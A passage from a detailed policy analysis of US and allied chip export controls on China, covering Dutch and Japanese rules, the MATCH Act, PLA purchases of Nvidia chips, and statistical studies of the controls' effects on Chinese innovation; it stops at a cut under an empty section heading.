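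In late 2026, both countries still required licenses for the tools on their lists. They also still let their companies maintain machines in Chinese factories, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

The Dutch aims suggest that the government had its own security and commercial reasons for joining. American pressure was probably important too. ASML's DUV machines contain American technology, so the United States could have restricted them itself under the foreign direct product rule. By adopting national controls, the Dutch government kept control of most licensing decisions, and its takeover of licensing for the two older machines in 2024 fits a wish to keep that control. Because the 2023 understanding is secret, it is impossible to say how much each reason mattered.

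The months between announcement and enforcement gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile. They imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that CSIS cites. Most of the equipment came from Japan and the Netherlands.

### What the allies' laws allow

The Netherlands based its regulation on an article of EU law that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Japan used its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Both laws work well for controlling a type of machine, but they give officials fewer ways to control who receives it or how the buyer uses it. CSIS compared the powers in early 2025:

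| Power | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require licenses for a listed type of tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict sales to named companies | Yes, through the Entity List | Only through sanctions | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Restrict goods because of their use in making advanced chips | Yes | No | No |
| Stop citizens from helping Chinese chip factories | Yes | No | No |
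| Control foreign-made goods through the technology behind them | Yes | No | No |

Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese engineers could still support advanced chip production in China, and that their employers could still sell Chinese toolmakers parts that American competitors could not.

Companies can get around export controls by moving production abroad. After Japan tightened licensing in 2019 for several chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea, Japanese companies moved production to subsidiaries there. This was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule. CSIS nevertheless concludes that weak legal powers do not fully explain why Japan and the Netherlands did less than Washington wanted. Both governments had enough authority to control the most important machines but used only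 part of it.

### Who gained and lost sales

If allies sell what American companies cannot, controls may redirect trade more than they reduce it. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) tested this in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, using monthly export data from January 2017 to August 2024. The data cover 32 product categories and seven exporters: the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. They examined four rounds of US controls, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023.

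The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in exports of controlled products to China with the change for products and destinations that the controls did not affect. They also adjusted for monthly shifts in total trade between each pair of countries and in each exporter's worldwide sales of each product.

| Exports to China | Estimated effect of US controls |
|---|---|
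| US chips | 21% decrease |
| US chipmaking equipment | No statistically significant effect |
| Equipment from the other exporters, on average | 66.2% increase |
| EU equipment | 139% increase |
| Japanese equipment | 65% increase |

The average increase in equipment exports is worth about $11.45 billion a year. It appeared after about eight months and persisted. Taiwan was the only exporter besides the United States whose sales fell, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close ties with the American chip industry. They calculate that the controls reduced US chip exports about as much as an export tax of 4–7% would have, and raised other countries' equipment exports as much as a subsidy of 4–13% would have.

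The timing suggests that the allied rules did not close the gap. The estimated increase was 28% for the October 2022 round and 74.2% for the November 2023 round, when the Japanese and Dutch controls were already in force. China could evidently still buy a great deal that the allied lists did not cover.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The method cannot separate the effect of the US controls from other causes of rising Chinese demand for the same equipment, such as the government's long-planned factory-building program. Many of the new factories make older kinds of chips, and the trade categories are too broad to show which machines went where. The data also record where a machine was made, not who owns the company that made it, so some of the exports from Singapore may be American companies' products. Even so, the large increase in European and Japanese sales is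 hard to reconcile with the idea that China had to manage without foreign tools after 2022. Researchers who study the acceleration claim should therefore not credit all of China's later progress to domestic technology.

Bonnet and colleagues conclude that multilateral coordination may work better than unilateral controls. American toolmakers conclude that they bear the costs of a policy that their foreign competitors profit from.

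### Servicing and the MATCH Act

This complaint is strongest when it comes to maintenance. US rules bar American toolmakers from servicing equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so. Servicing brings in as much as 25% of some toolmakers' income, according to ChinaTalk.

Restricting maintenance could also be powerful, because it affects machines that China already owns. ASML and Tokyo Electron station engineers at the factories full time to calibrate tools, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this help. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could go to work for the factories directly, and unauthorized suppliers already sell many of the parts. Lithography machines would be the hardest to keep running, since they regularly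 need new lasers and China has no comparable machines of its own.

The proposed remedy in Congress is the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in April. A House version is nearly identical in substance. The Senate bill would work in stages:

- Within 60 days, the Commerce and State departments would list the tools that China cannot make in sufficient quality and quantity. "Sufficient" quantity means enough to meet 75% of demand from China and other countries of concern. All immersion DUV machines would be on the list automatically.
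- Diplomats would ask allies to refuse licenses for exporting these tools to China. Allies would also have to stop their companies from supplying or servicing equipment at advanced Chinese chip factories and at any facility run by certain companies, including SMIC and Huawei.
- After 150 days, the departments would have to certify whether each ally had complied. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
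- If an ally had not complied and diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself.

The bill would reach foreign machines by covering any tool that contains any American content or chips presumed to come from American technology. The December 2024 US rule already relies on a similar presumption, under which, CSIS points out, practically every chip in the world counts as American. The bill also defines servicing broadly, to include remote software updates, training and troubleshooting. Factories in China that foreign companies already own would be exempt from the countrywide ban.

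The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), who is the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, justifies the bill by arguing that chipmaking tools support China's military modernization. The bill states that the best way to align the allies' controls is a diplomatic agreement, helped by "positive incentives".

The Dutch government has fought the MATCH Act for months. It joined the US-led chip alliance in June partly to show that it was a reliable partner (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). Days earlier, ASML had denied an American accusation that one of its most advanced machines had reached China. Nobody has published evidence for the accusation. In November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd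 Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Members of the Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, warning that the bill could damage the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

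ASML has a large stake in the outcome, though China's share of its revenue is shrinking, from nearly a third in 2025 to an expected fifth or so in 2026. Demand for AI chips elsewhere brought record quarterly sales of €11.7 billion in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. He has an obvious reason to make this version of the acceleration claim. It is more plausible for etching and deposition, where Chinese tools are already good, than for lithography, where they are well behind.

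The other main objection concerns relations with allies. ChinaTalk recalls that the Reagan administration tried in 1982 to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline and gave up within months. But it considers the present dispute less dangerous. The pipeline mattered to European energy security, whereas sales of chipmaking tools matter mostly to a few companies, and the United States has been negotiating over them for years.

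In early December, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said that the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Late on December 8, negotiators released the text of the annual defense bill with the act included, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of other outlets' reporting. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill. Reuters reported in late November that if the MATCH Act becomes law, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it.

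### Pressure from China

China has pressed both countries not to restrict exports. CSIS reports that China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, warned that China "won't just swallow this". In April 2023 China's foreign minister urged his Japanese counterpart not to help the United States contain China's chip industry. On July 3, three days after the Dutch government published its regulation, China announced that it would require licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe retaliation if Japan tightened its controls further, and that Toyota feared losing access to minerals it needs for cars.

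Other Chinese measures against the two countries had different causes. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips in October 2025 after the Dutch government decided to take control of the company, which is Chinese-owned and based in the Netherlands. Carmakers around the world ran short of the chips within weeks. In January 2026 China banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about defending Taiwan. Counting these measures as responses to the chip controls would overstate the diplomatic harm the controls caused.

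China's state-run *Global Times* also presented the Dutch objections to the MATCH Act as proof that American policy harms allies' sovereignty (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). The Dutch government does object to Washington making the decision for it, but it has not proposed repealing its own controls, and Japan has kept its controls too.

### Allied diplomacy on military AI

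The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in February 2023, about three weeks after the press reported its understanding with Washington on export controls. Both the Netherlands and Japan endorsed that summit's text, and they have continued to endorse the summits' texts since their own controls took effect. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI. Export controls did not make either the Netherlands or Japan less willing to cooperate on military AI.

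Their participation, however, is weak evidence about the cooperation claim, which concerns the countries the controls target. China's response to Dutch-backed initiatives is more relevant. China endorsed the first REAIM text, before the Dutch rules existed, but not the later ones. This order of events fits the claim, but the United States also declined to endorse the 2026 text, even though its chip supply had not been cut off.

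## How much does China's military depend on the controlled chips?

Washington restricts chip sales to all of China chiefly to slow the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). That reasoning holds only if the PLA needs the restricted chips or benefits when Chinese companies have them. Most military computing is secret, so researchers rely largely on purchasing notices published by PLA units. Units have clearly kept looking for American chips since 2022, but it is much less certain how many they received or how much difference the chips made.

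### What PLA units ask for

The broadest study is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers searched a larger body of procurement documents for keywords, then used a language model to identify those about AI and translate them. They read a large subset themselves, looking for requests about command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

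The researchers define "AI-related" broadly, including drones, data storage, virtual reality and hardware that might support AI, so the total is not a count of AI systems. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that units were experimenting. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

PLA units wanted software to find ships, submarines and satellites, and to merge data from radar, cameras and other sensors. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others asked for deepfake generators, or for tools to predict political unrest from news and social media. Many requests were for decision-support software, which sorts information for commanders and helps them choose what to do. Probasco and colleagues think such software interests the PLA partly because its leaders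 distrust their officers' judgment.

The study mentions requests for Nvidia and AMD chips but does not count them. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a later paper by two of its authors, McFaul and Bresnick, reports hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, which is probably a small share of the PLA's AI-related requests. Counts for DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, are lower. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens over six months, on a procurement platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day.

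These documents leave out classified purchases, and a request does not prove that a supplier delivered anything or that the product worked. CSET also withheld references to individual documents, which are no longer online, so outsiders cannot easily check its reading of them. It did not count requests by technique or military task, because many were too vague or covered several at once. As a result, nobody can use the study to calculate what share of the PLA's AI projects needs advanced chips.

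### Buying chips through intermediaries

The PLA can benefit from American chips by buying or renting them, or by adopting models that civilian companies have trained on them.

McFaul and Bresnick give several examples of attempts to get the chips themselves. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s for electromagnetic and infrared modeling with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Two months later another request specified a server with H20s. In July 2024 a unit sought time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to provide Nvidia's A100 or its older V100.

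WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers a longer period. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 named a particular chip:

| Nvidia chip | Records | Export status for China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | Restricted since late 2023 |
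| H100 | 58 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | Restricted since late 2023 |

Because the records begin in 2019, some of the A100 records may predate the ban. But WireScreen reports that purchases continued after each round of controls, through 374 suppliers ranging from large listed companies to one-employee shell companies. Some military buyers asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, which made the purchase look domestic. The PLA's logistics force agreed to rent about $2.8 million worth of computing time from a Chinese company, which involves no shipment that customs officers could stop.

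WireScreen's title overstates its evidence. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, the same records do not show whether controlled chips reached the military. In 2022, for instance, Sitonholy, then an Nvidia partner, won a contract to supply accelerators to a PLA cyber unit, but no record confirms that it delivered them. The US government sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernization.

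Patents are better evidence of possession, since an inventor who describes training a model on A100s probably had access to some. Reuters found that the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and a group of sanctioned universities with defense ties filed 35 patent applications mentioning A100s over about two years, and 15 mentioning Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters could not tell whether the A100s had arrived before the ban.

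Some purchases are recent enough to rule out old stock. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) identifies at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers often hid the chips in large orders for many products. In October 2026, a university with close PLA ties bought H200s despite being on a US export blacklist (Baptista, 2026, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*). Washington's January 2026 policy on H200 sales excludes military users.

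The confirmed quantities are small. The 56 chips in C4ADS's data amount to less than 3% of the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. A possible exception is the largest contract in WireScreen's data, in which the National University of Defense Technology awarded about $55 million for a cluster of 474 computers. If each computer had eight accelerators, which is common, the cluster would have nearly 3,800. But the award alone does not prove that the university received that many American chips.

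### Adopting civilian models

DeepSeek shows how the PLA can benefit from chips it doesn't own. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek train its V3 model efficiently. Training took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek was a civilian laboratory and was not on any US blacklist. PLA hospitals and mobilization planners have reportedly used its models since. McFaul and Bresnick also found PLA units seeking the models to control groups of drones, train for cyberattacks and spread propaganda.

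The chairman concluded that exporters cannot reliably separate civilian from military customers in China. Even an honest civilian customer can unknowingly supply the military by publishing a model. Once DeepSeek has put a model online, a PLA unit can download it, and export controls cannot reverse that.

The unit does not need American chips to run the model, either. According to the Jamestown Foundation, one of the largest contractors supplying DeepSeek-based systems to the PLA builds them mainly on Huawei processors. DeepSeek also optimized its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei chips, though a US official said the company trained it on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips (Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026)).

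Chinese companies have relied on American technology most for training AI models. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* finds that developers used Western hardware to train more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. Chinese companies could buy the best American chips freely for most of those years, so the figure reflects preference as well as need. At least one Chinese company has since trained a very large model on domestic chips.

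Controls that slow civilian laboratories should therefore delay the models available to the PLA, but the military effect of that delay is uncertain. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire credits the controls with helping the United States gain a lead of about seven months. Michael Horowitz, writing in the same collection, argues that military power depends more on putting good-enough models to use quickly and widely than on such a lead. On his view, a seven-month delay could matter less than how quickly the PLA adopts AI. Chinese military researchers have complained that DeepSeek models respond at uneven speeds and sometimes assign targets too aggressively. Better chips might help with speed but would not make commanders trust the models' answers.

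### Which military uses need the most computing power

Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, classifies language models, data fusion (combining information from many sensors) and decision support as uses that need advanced computing. Computer vision, such as recognizing a vehicle in a drone's video, can often run on much weaker chips.

A drone can analyze images with a chip far below the US export thresholds. If a compact vision model needs 30 billion operations to check one image, and the drone checks 30 images a second, it needs 0.9 trillion operations a second. Multiplying that by 8, for 8-bit operations, gives a total processing performance of about 7, while the US thresholds for data-center chips start at 1,600. Even if the chip achieved only a tenth of its rated speed, a score of 72 would be enough, so controls on advanced AI chips cannot keep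 this ability from the PLA.

Running a large language model takes far more hardware, but still not much by the standards of a national military. DeepSeek's R1 model has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A single server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of chip memory, enough to hold the model. The PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s planned to use a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, which would fit in the memory of two H100s at two bytes each. The laboratory therefore seems to have wanted the chips to run or adapt finished models, since sixteen would be far too few to train a leading one.

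| Use | Hardware needed | What the controls can do |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects from a drone | One small chip | Almost nothing |
| Running a language model for one headquarters | Roughly one server | Raise the price and cause delays |
| Data fusion and decision support across the armed forces | Many servers, some of them on ships or vehicles | Limit speed and scale |
| Training a leading language model | Thousands of matching chips for weeks or months | Slow the work and limit its scale |

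Data fusion can require little computing power, as in combining reports from two radars, or a great deal, as in mapping ocean noise, temperature and salinity to help detect submarines. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for extra storage and computing power for this kind of mapping.

A task can need advanced computing without needing American chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of three to five recent Huawei chips when running models, and eight to ten when training them. A military data center can make up the difference in running models by installing more Huawei chips. That is harder on a ship or in a command vehicle, where space, power and cooling are limited.

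### Would the PLA rely on Nvidia?

Nvidia disputes the military case for the controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. Washington could cut off supplies and support, and Chinese officers might worry about hidden access to their systems. Nvidia also says that China has more than enough domestic chips for every military use, and it told The Wire China that the PLA's supposed dependence amounts to "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". A company spokesperson argued that an advanced AI system usually takes at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*.

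Procurement records show the PLA buying American chips, but also suggest that it relies on them less than it used to. In a study that predates the October 2022 controls, CSET identified 97 AI chips in PLA purchase records. Nearly all were American designs, and CSET found no contracts for Chinese-designed AI chips. In many newer requests, the PLA requires domestic technology. A Jamestown researcher also saw the PLA make more use in 2025 of contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware, although Reuters could not confirm this. The controls may have caused part of the shift, but Beijing was already pressing Chinese organizations to buy domestic technology.

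Nvidia's argument about numbers is weaker than it looks, because public records show only some of the PLA's purchases and Nvidia leaves out civilian models trained on its products. The company also has an obvious interest in selling to China. Still, if many PLA projects need only a few dozen chips, they will be hard to stop with export controls.

*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favors strict controls, argues that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, without warranties or updates. Training a large model requires a steady supply of matching hardware. This is a good defense of the controls as a limit on training, but it implies that a laboratory that wants sixteen chips may well find them.

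It is harder to judge whether China has enough domestic chips for its armed forces. DeepSeek admitted in April 2026 that it lacked the chips to offer its best V4 model to most customers, but Beijing could supply the military first and make civilian users wait. The best evidence that the PLA itself has been short of chips is the failed tenders and supply problems that WireScreen found, along with a remark by Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research center at the National University of Defense Technology. He told Reuters in 2024 that US restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". In November 2026 a commission that advises Congress reported that Chinese processors still lagged and that the PLA was still seeking Nvidia's (AsiaOne, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026).

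### What the controls can withhold

The controls can deny China a large, dependable supply of the best chips. This slows the civilian laboratories whose models the PLA adopts and makes it more expensive to run large models throughout the armed forces. The controls cannot stop the PLA from using computer vision on drones, published models or small batches of smuggled chips. Bresnick, who supports stricter controls, calls the controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon more time.

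If Washington offered to relax the controls in a negotiation, Chinese AI companies would benefit most at first. The PLA would gain more slowly, mostly through better civilian models. Beijing would therefore have commercial reasons to want the offer, but little military reason to accept limits on its weapons in return. The offer would also lose value as Chinese chips improved. Beijing may already value access less than Washington assumes. In June 2026, five months after the United States opened the way for H200 sales, Bresnick noted that the Chinese government had still not approved imports.

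## What do statistical studies show about controls and Chinese innovation?

The most detailed study of the claim that export controls accelerate Chinese innovation supports it, but that study concerns an American rule from 2007. Chinese companies that lost access to certain imports under the rule later did more research and applied for more patents than comparable companies. Results are mixed for firms on the Entity List. Some studies find more research, while others find no change or fewer patents. None of these studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 controls on Chinese chip technology.

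### The 2007 military end-use rule

In June 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licenses for certain goods, including some semiconductors, if an American exporter knew or should have known they were for military use in China. Many exporters could not tell which Chinese customers had military ties, so they avoided civilian customers too.

A July 2006 draft of the rule covered 77 categories of physical goods. After public comments, officials reviewed how useful each item was to a military, how much of it the United States exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They dropped 18 categories and controlled the other 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59. Both groups used foreign goods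 that Washington had considered controlling, so they should resemble each other more than importers resemble Chinese firms in general.

The researchers then made a difference-in-differences comparison of the years before and after the rule:

effect = change among importers of controlled goods − change among importers of dropped goods

About 12% of the firms applied for a patent in a typical year before 2007. Suppose that share later rose to 20% among importers of controlled goods and 17.2% among importers of dropped goods. The first group gained 8 percentage points and the second 5.2, so the estimated effect is 2.8 points. The later shares are invented, but 2.8 points is the study's actual estimate. The subtraction removes anything that raised patenting equally in both groups, such as China's general patent boom. The researchers also adjusted for lasting differences between firms, yearly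 changes in each county, and each firm's earlier growth, research and patenting. Their data covered about 10,400 importers from 2000 to 2013.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the 2007 rule |
|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the United States, by value | 89.5% decrease |
| Controlled goods imported from all countries, by value | 55.4% decrease |
| R&D spending | 49.1% increase |
| Patent applications | 41.3% increase |
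| Patent applications in controlled technologies | 65.1% increase |
| Inventors named on applications | 30.4% increase |
| Domestic suppliers' patent applications in controlled technologies | 361% increase |

The comparison assumes that the two groups would have developed in parallel without the rule, as their research and patenting did before 2007. A gap then opened within two years and lasted until the data end in 2013. Importers also applied for more patents in fields unrelated to the controlled goods, so they did more than copy what they could no longer buy. But their sales fell by 3.4% relative to the comparison firms.

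The two groups imported somewhat different goods. Electrical machinery was the largest category of controlled goods, while optical and surgical instruments were prominent among the dropped ones. If Chinese electronics companies were about to innovate faster anyway, the estimated effect of the rule would include some of that growth. Liu and colleagues tested for this by pairing each affected firm with an unaffected one that was very similar in industry, size, growth and past research. The effects on patents and inventors remained, but the effect on R&D spending was no longer statistically significant.

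The 49.1% figure is also fragile because it depends on the unit of money used to record R&D spending. Only about a third of the firms reported any R&D before 2007, and an ordinary logarithm cannot handle zeros, so the researchers used a similar function that can (the inverse hyperbolic sine). With this function, a firm that goes from no R&D to some R&D counts for more when the unit is smaller. The rule made firms 3.6 percentage points more likely to do any R&D, so recording the same spending in units a thousand times smaller would add about 0.25 to the estimated coefficient of 0.395 (0.036 × 6.9, where 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000). The reported increase would then be about 90% instead of 49%. The 3.6-point estimate does not depend on the unit, so it is a safer guide.

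The 361% increase in patent applications among suppliers is small in absolute terms because these firms had filed very few patents in the controlled technologies. The estimate amounts to about 0.07 more applications per supplier per year, or on the order of 100 a year across the 1,321 affected suppliers in the sample. The suppliers' R&D spending did not measurably rise.

The researchers identified suppliers from tax invoices that begin only in 2014, and assumed that the same firms had been suppliers before 2007. The sample may therefore overrepresent companies that developed a replacement and won customers with it, while missing those that tried and failed. The comparison suppliers have the same problem, which reduces the bias but may not remove it.

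### Companies on the Entity List

The United States never added more than 25 Chinese firms to the Entity List in a year before 2018, but it has added an average of about 140 a year since then.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examines these companies' finances. The three researchers work at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. They found 1,227 Chinese names on the list, but only 149 had enough financial records between 2012 and 2024 for the analysis. Using a difference-in-differences method designed for companies sanctioned in different years, they estimated that listing reduced revenue by 58%, cash by 51%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. Profit and the usual measures of solvency did not change significantly.

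Revenue losses grew from 35% after one year to 82% after five, although the five-year figure comes only from companies that Washington listed before 2020. The evidence that companies survived is weaker, because the sample excludes firms without at least three years of accounts after their listing, and so misses any that collapsed sooner. The study did not measure innovation. Intangible assets, which include patents and licenses, fell sharply and then partly recovered in the fourth and fifth years. Albertson and colleagues suggest that new patents explain the recovery, but they could not see what the assets were.

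*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank working paper, compares sanctioned Chinese firms with others in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Its data cover about 28,000 Chinese companies, 182 of them sanctioned. The main analysis covers firms that Washington sanctioned between 2013 and 2019. Sanctions reduced these firms' patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when patents were weighted by citations from later patents, a common measure of quality.

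Applications to foreign patent offices also fell, though a company that expects to sell less abroad has less reason to seek patents there. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. If foreign inventors became more reluctant to cite a sanctioned company, its patents would look weaker even if its inventions were as good as before.

Two studies examine research spending by companies on Chinese stock exchanges. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that the controls raised manufacturers' R&D intensity (R&D relative to company size) by 16.58% the following year. It also found little or no improvement in innovation output, and in some cases a decline.

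Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no significant change in sanctioned companies' R&D spending or R&D intensity. They used data from 2015 to 2022 and matched sanctioned companies with others that had similar productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies, because more productive and heavily subsidized companies were more likely to be sanctioned. They also found that sanctioned companies' total assets fell by about 6% in the first year and their government subsidies rose by about 23%.

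| Study | Companies | Period | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 sanctioned firms, public and private | 2012–2024 | Much smaller firms, no clear change in solvency |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 sanctioned firms with patents | 2006–2021 | Fewer and less-cited patents |
| Hu and colleagues | Publicly traded manufacturers | 2013–2022 | Higher R&D intensity, little or no gain in output |
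| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturing and information technology firms | 2015–2022 | No significant change in R&D |

### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the use of ratios. If a company has assets of 100 million yuan and spends 5 million on R&D, its R&D intensity is 5%. If its assets then fall by 6% and its R&D spending stays the same, its intensity rises by 6.4%, to about 5.3%. Hayakawa and Yang think this may explain why earlier studies found increases.

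A 6% fall in assets would explain less than half of the 16.58% rise in R&D intensity. The 36% fall that Albertson and colleagues found would raise intensity by 56% even if R&D spending did not change, which is more than enough to explain the result. But their sample includes private companies and their estimate averages several years, so it may not apply to the manufacturers that Hu and colleagues studied. In one test, Hu and colleagues also found that R&D spending itself increased, though Hayakawa and Yang object that the test did not account for how the US government selects companies.

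Hayakawa and Yang's results have weaknesses. The fall in assets disappeared when they used the same statistical method as Albertson and colleagues. They also counted a publicly traded company as sanctioned if it belonged to the same corporate group as a firm on the list, although the restrictions do not automatically extend to sister companies. If many of those companies could still buy American goods, the study would understate the effect on firms that could not.

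Huawei's spending illustrates why a rise in R&D after a sanction is weak evidence of acceleration. Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. The company's R&D spending grew from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, or about 12% a year, but it had grown by about 19% a year between 2015 and 2018. The figures show no upward break from the earlier trend, though one company's record cannot establish what it would have spent without the sanctions, especially since they cut its sales.

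Research spending and patents also measure different stages of innovation. A company that has to redesign its products around missing American parts may spend more on engineers and still produce fewer new inventions. Hu and colleagues' finding that R&D intensity rose and the World Bank paper's finding that patents fell could therefore both be right.

The effect also depends on what a company loses. Cao and colleagues found that the decline in patents came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. After listing, these companies had fewer American co-inventors on their patents. Sanctioned companies without such partners applied for more patents overall, apparently because more of them applied in any given year. The 2007 rule mainly took away goods, which a company can try to replace through its own research, whereas losing a research partner leaves it less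 able to do that research. The largest patent holders in each industry had smaller declines, which also suggests that companies respond better when they have more knowledge of their own.

Timing may explain some of the remaining differences between the studies. Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, studied publicly traded companies from 2010 to 2017. They found that controls reduced innovation in the short term by lowering the quality of imports, shrinking overseas business and diverting money from R&D. In the long term, controls pushed companies to do more of their own research. Hayakawa and Yang could follow companies for only about a year after their listing, while Liu and colleagues followed importers for six years. But the World Bank researchers found that the fall in high-technology patents grew after two years, so innovation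 does not always recover with time.

### Subsidies and the comparison firms

Government subsidies complicate every estimate of how sanctioned companies responded. If Beijing raised a company's subsidies because Washington had sanctioned it, the research they funded is partly an effect of the controls, but not if the company would have received the money anyway. The 23% increase that Hayakawa and Yang found appeared only in the first year of listing, which fits a direct response. It was concentrated among companies whose license applications faced a presumption of denial. Companies that faced case-by-case review built up inventories instead.

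Over the longer term, state support grew for reasons largely unrelated to any one sanction. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) attributes much of China's industrial progress to planning and massive public funding in the decade since the Made in China 2025 program began.

The studies also differ on which companies responded most. Private companies drove the increase in research after the 2007 rule, though the sample contained few state-owned ones. Hu and colleagues found a stronger response among state-owned companies and those in industries that the government favored. This suggests that official support played a larger role in the later response than in the earlier one, which owed more to commercial need.

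Another problem is that controls may also affect the unsanctioned companies used for comparison. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found that after Washington restricted a Chinese company, its American suppliers became more likely to drop other Chinese customers too, probably because they feared that those customers would pass on restricted technology. Cao and colleagues also found that patenting fell among unsanctioned Chinese companies in the same technical fields as sanctioned ones.

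Difference-in-differences studies treat unsanctioned companies as unaffected by the controls. If an unsanctioned company loses its American suppliers and hires engineers to replace their products, the method subtracts its extra research from the estimated effect, even though the controls caused it. For the same reason, these studies cannot detect a national response that helps sanctioned and unsanctioned companies equally, such as a state fund for the whole chip industry. The claim that controls accelerate Chinese innovation is largely about that kind of response.

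### New business for Chinese suppliers

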